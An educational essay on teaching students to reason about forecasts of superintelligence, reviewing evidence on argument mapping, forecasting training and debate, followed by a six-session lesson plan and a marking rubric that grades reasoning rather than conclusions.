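Argument mapping has some of the best evidence of any method for teaching reasoning. Students put a text's conclusion in a box, put the premises in boxes underneath, and draw lines to show which premises support what. In 2018 Simon Cullen and colleagues reported on a twelve-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students mapped passages of philosophy and got individual feedback every week. On logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school entrance test, the seminar students improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than a comparison group. A gain of that size would take an average student to roughly the 76th percentile. But the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of student who signs up for it.

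The evidence on forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community funded from 2011 to 2015. The team randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training in habits such as starting from how often similar events have happened. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores, which measure error, were 6–11% lower than the control group's. This gain is small but impressive for so little training. The questions were mostly about international politics over the following months, so the result is weak evidence about whether training improves forecasts for 2040.

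Debate works better when students have to change sides. In a method called constructive controversy, pairs argue for an assigned position, swap positions, then drop both and write a joint report. In a 2009 review, David and Roger Johnson estimated that it raised achievement by about 0.7 standard deviations more than simply seeking agreement, and 0.4 more than ordinary debate. The Johnsons developed the method, so independent confirmation would be useful. Ordinary competitive debate has more modest support. Using ten years of Boston public school records, Beth Schueler and Katherine Larned found that joining a debate team raised English scores by about 0.13 standard deviations.

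None of these studies was about advanced AI, and their effect sizes aren't comparable, since a law-school test and a school English exam measure different things. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, where weeks of reading and questioning hardly changed the views of either the worried group or the sceptics. The participants had settled views, and students may be more flexible. Still, a teacher shouldn't expect her class to end up agreeing, or treat continued disagreement as failure.

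### Six sessions

The following plan gives each session one exercise. It assumes about ninety minutes a session and at least a week between them.

In the first session, students sort a dozen statements from the news, such as Alexandr Wang's "superintelligence is arriving", Melanie Mitchell's "nowhere near" and Jerry Kaplan's "a made-up risk". They decide which of the five claims each statement is about, then whether it is settled, open or too vague to judge. Pairs compare their answers and rewrite one vague statement to include a date, a list of tasks and a measure of success. Before leaving, each student writes down probabilities for ten events that will be decided within three weeks, such as whether Epoch AI's index will show a model above 170 on a given day.

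In the second session, students map Chalmers's argument, and can use an existing map of his paper as a model. Each student then adds an objection and must place it under the premise it challenges. Dreyfus's point about skill belongs under the first premise and Thorstad's point about diminishing returns under the last. Beginners tend to attach every objection to the conclusion, so the teacher should keep asking which premise would be false if the objection were right.

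In the third exercise, students use a spreadsheet to model ten doublings of software efficiency. The first doubling takes one year, and each later one takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β at 1, the returns to research, *r*, equal λ. The ten doublings take about 20 years when *r* is 0.8, 7.5 years when it is 1.1 and 3.3 years when it is 1.5. Students then start *r* at 1.2 and lower it to 0.7 after the fifth doubling, as might happen if experiments became scarce. Progress speeds up for almost four years before it slows, and the ten doublings take about 9.5 years, compared with 5.8 if *r* stays at 1.2. Finally, each student writes a paragraph on which published estimate of *r* they find most credible and why.

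By the fourth session the outcomes of the ten events are known, and students can work out their Brier scores. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who says 80% every time and is right on eight of the ten scores 0.16. Someone equally accurate who says 100% every time gets a worse score, 0.20, because the extra confidence raises the score on the two misses by more than it lowers it on the eight correct answers. Students often find it harder to score well than they expect. When the teacher of the existential-risk course gave a similar test in Munich, on 25 difficult statements about the course material, roughly half the class did worse than if they had answered 50% throughout.

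The scores shouldn't count towards the grade. A student whose 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated should average 0.16 in the long run, but on ten questions luck alone could easily move her average to 0.10 or 0.22. The useful part is the review, in which she picks her worst forecast and explains whether she reasoned badly or was merely unlucky.

For the fifth session, students read Steven Pinker's open letter of September 2026 to Scott Alexander and the reply on Alexander's blog, then write a 200-word defence of the one they disagree with. A classmate who agrees with that writer judges whether the writer would accept the defence as his own view, and names anything missing. The defence only has to be accurate, not convincing. "Pinker thinks AI is safe because it has no alpha-male instincts" would fail, because it leaves out his case for safety engineering. If the whole class takes one side,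 the teacher can invite an outsider who takes the other.

The last exercise is to write down what would change one's mind. Suppose a student gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2040. She thinks a certain result, such as AI speeding up research fivefold at a laboratory without extra chips, has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if she is wrong to be sceptical and a 20% chance if she is right. Seeing it would raise her estimate to 43%. Not seeing it should lower her estimate to 11%, which many people forget. Taking both outcomes together, the average has to come back to 20%:

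0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% ≈ 20%

where 0.28 is her overall chance of seeing the result. If a student says that one outcome would raise her estimate and the other would leave it unchanged, she has made a mistake.

### Marking the reasoning

Grant marks written work out of ten, with six points for content and four for writing. The content points are for understanding, critical engagement and use of the texts, and a student can earn them whatever conclusion they reach. The scheme below applies the same principle to the skills in the six sessions.

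| What the marker looks for | 4 marks | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|
| A definite claim | It has a date, a definition and a way to tell whether it came true | Nothing could show it to be wrong |
| An argument | The student finds the premise that matters most and supports it | The conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons |
| Evidence | Accurate, with its limits | Wrong, or about a different claim |
| The other side | Its supporters would accept the summary | Missing, or an attack on their motives |
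| Confidence | It fits the reasons, and the student says what would change it | Certainty without support, or no indication at all |

Students get no marks for the conclusion they reach. A cautious probability shouldn't earn more than a bold one, because a student can have good reasons for 90%. But students lose marks for factual mistakes, whichever side they argue.

Suppose the question is whether superintelligence will exist by 2040, and a student writes:

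> Superintelligence will definitely exist by 2040. AI is improving exponentially, as METR's graph proves, and even the heads of the AI companies say it's coming. People who deny it are just scared of being replaced.

Another student writes:

> I think there is a 25% chance that by the end of 2040 one AI will beat leading specialists at 95 of 100 cognitive tasks chosen in advance. METR's time horizons have grown very fast, but they come from self-contained tasks that are easy to check, and AI does much worse on research tasks in companies' own records. My forecast therefore depends on whether AI can improve as quickly at work that is hard to check. People who are more confident would say AI will soon do most AI research and close that gap. I think there is a 30% chance that by 2030 AI will complete most month-long research projects to an expert's satisfaction. I'll raise my forecast to 55%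 if it does and lower it to 12% if it doesn't.

| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| A definite claim | 1: a date but no definition | 4 |
| An argument | 1: assumes that one trend covers every ability | 3: finds the key premise but doesn't explain why hard-to-check work might lag |
| Evidence | 1: the trend is real, but a graph of past results can't prove a forecast | 4 |
| The other side | 0: explains the belief instead of answering it | 3: fair but brief |
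| Confidence | 0 | 4: the figures average to about 25%, as they should |
| Total | 3 out of 20 | 18 out of 20 |

The first answer would score no higher if the student had written that superintelligence is definitely a myth, that companies invented it to raise money and that believers have watched too many films. The second would still get 18 marks if the student had reached 70% with equally good reasons. Markers can check each other by writing sample answers of equal quality for opposite conclusions and asking a colleague to grade them. If the colleague gives the believer's version 18 and the sceptic's 14, they are marking the conclusion rather than the reasoning.
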